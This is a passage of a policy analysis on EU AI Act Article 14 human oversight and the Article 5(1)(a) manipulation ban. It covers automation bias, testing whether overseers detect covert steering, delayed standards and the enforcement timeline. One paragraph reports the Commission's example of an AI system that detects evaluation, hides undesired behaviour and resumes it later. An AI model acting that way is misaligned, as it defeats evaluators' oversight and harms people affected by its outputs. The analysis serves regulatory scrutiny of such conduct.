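Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Its full text, which Langer, Lazar and Baum reproduce, requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. This includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

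The article does not mention covert influence. A hiring program that transcribes some accents badly has a dysfunction, but a program that its developer designed to favour certain applicants may be working as intended. An overseer would recognise the second program's behaviour as unexpected only if they knew what a neutral version would do.

The article comes closest to addressing the overseer's own susceptibility when it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An overseer can know about this tendency without noticing when it affects a decision, and a warning about it might only make a hiring manager more suspicious of every recommendation.

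Article 14 sets a specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less if both people find the same faces confusing. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing and border control.

Article 5(1)(a) protects the awareness of the person being influenced, while Article 14 relies on the awareness of the person overseeing the system. These are the same person when a hiring program's scores influence the manager who is supposed to check them. If the program changes the manager's decisions without the manager noticing, Article 5(1)(a) may apply, with the rejected applicants as the people harmed. But a manager who doesn't notice the influence also can't provide the oversight that Article 14 expects.

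The Commission gives one example of deception aimed at oversight, in which an AI system learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, suppresses its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission says in its guidelines that this defies human oversight and may be illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Here the evaluators need to detect the deception, and users' awareness is weak evidence of whether evaluators can.

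### Checklists or tests of detection

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether the company has told its overseers about automation bias, trained them and given them a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode those outputs correctly.

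Reviewer C, who cannot tell steered transcripts from clean ones, could pass the checklist. An empirical test would reveal the problem if it included both good and bad outputs.

As a compromise, Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether overseers can detect the influence. Every box would be ticked for reviewer C, so nothing would prompt the test. It would be safer to require at least a small detection test whenever a company relies on overseers to catch a serious harm.

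The authors also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For Article 14, these methods include confirming that an operator can take control, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and checking that the organisation has documented its oversight. Only the assessment of supervision and intervention could reveal whether overseers notice anything, and only if the assessor measures detection.

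Official standards could settle how to do this, but they are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest.

### What applied in December 2026

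Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and Article 14 unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Partly because of the missing standards, it also postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

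The ban on harmful manipulation is therefore in force before the duty to enable human oversight. No decision applying Article 5(1)(a) appears to have been published yet. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026. National enforcement started slowly. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

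The amended Act makes the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would usually be responsible for a purchasing assistant that a company builds on another developer's model.

The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems, explain how the systems work and keep relevant data. It can also appoint independent experts. These powers could give investigators the logs and instructions that outside researchers usually lack, and perhaps let them compare a steering system with a neutral version. Investigators could then measure the system's influence and people's ability to detect it, although the Act does not specify how much detection is enough.
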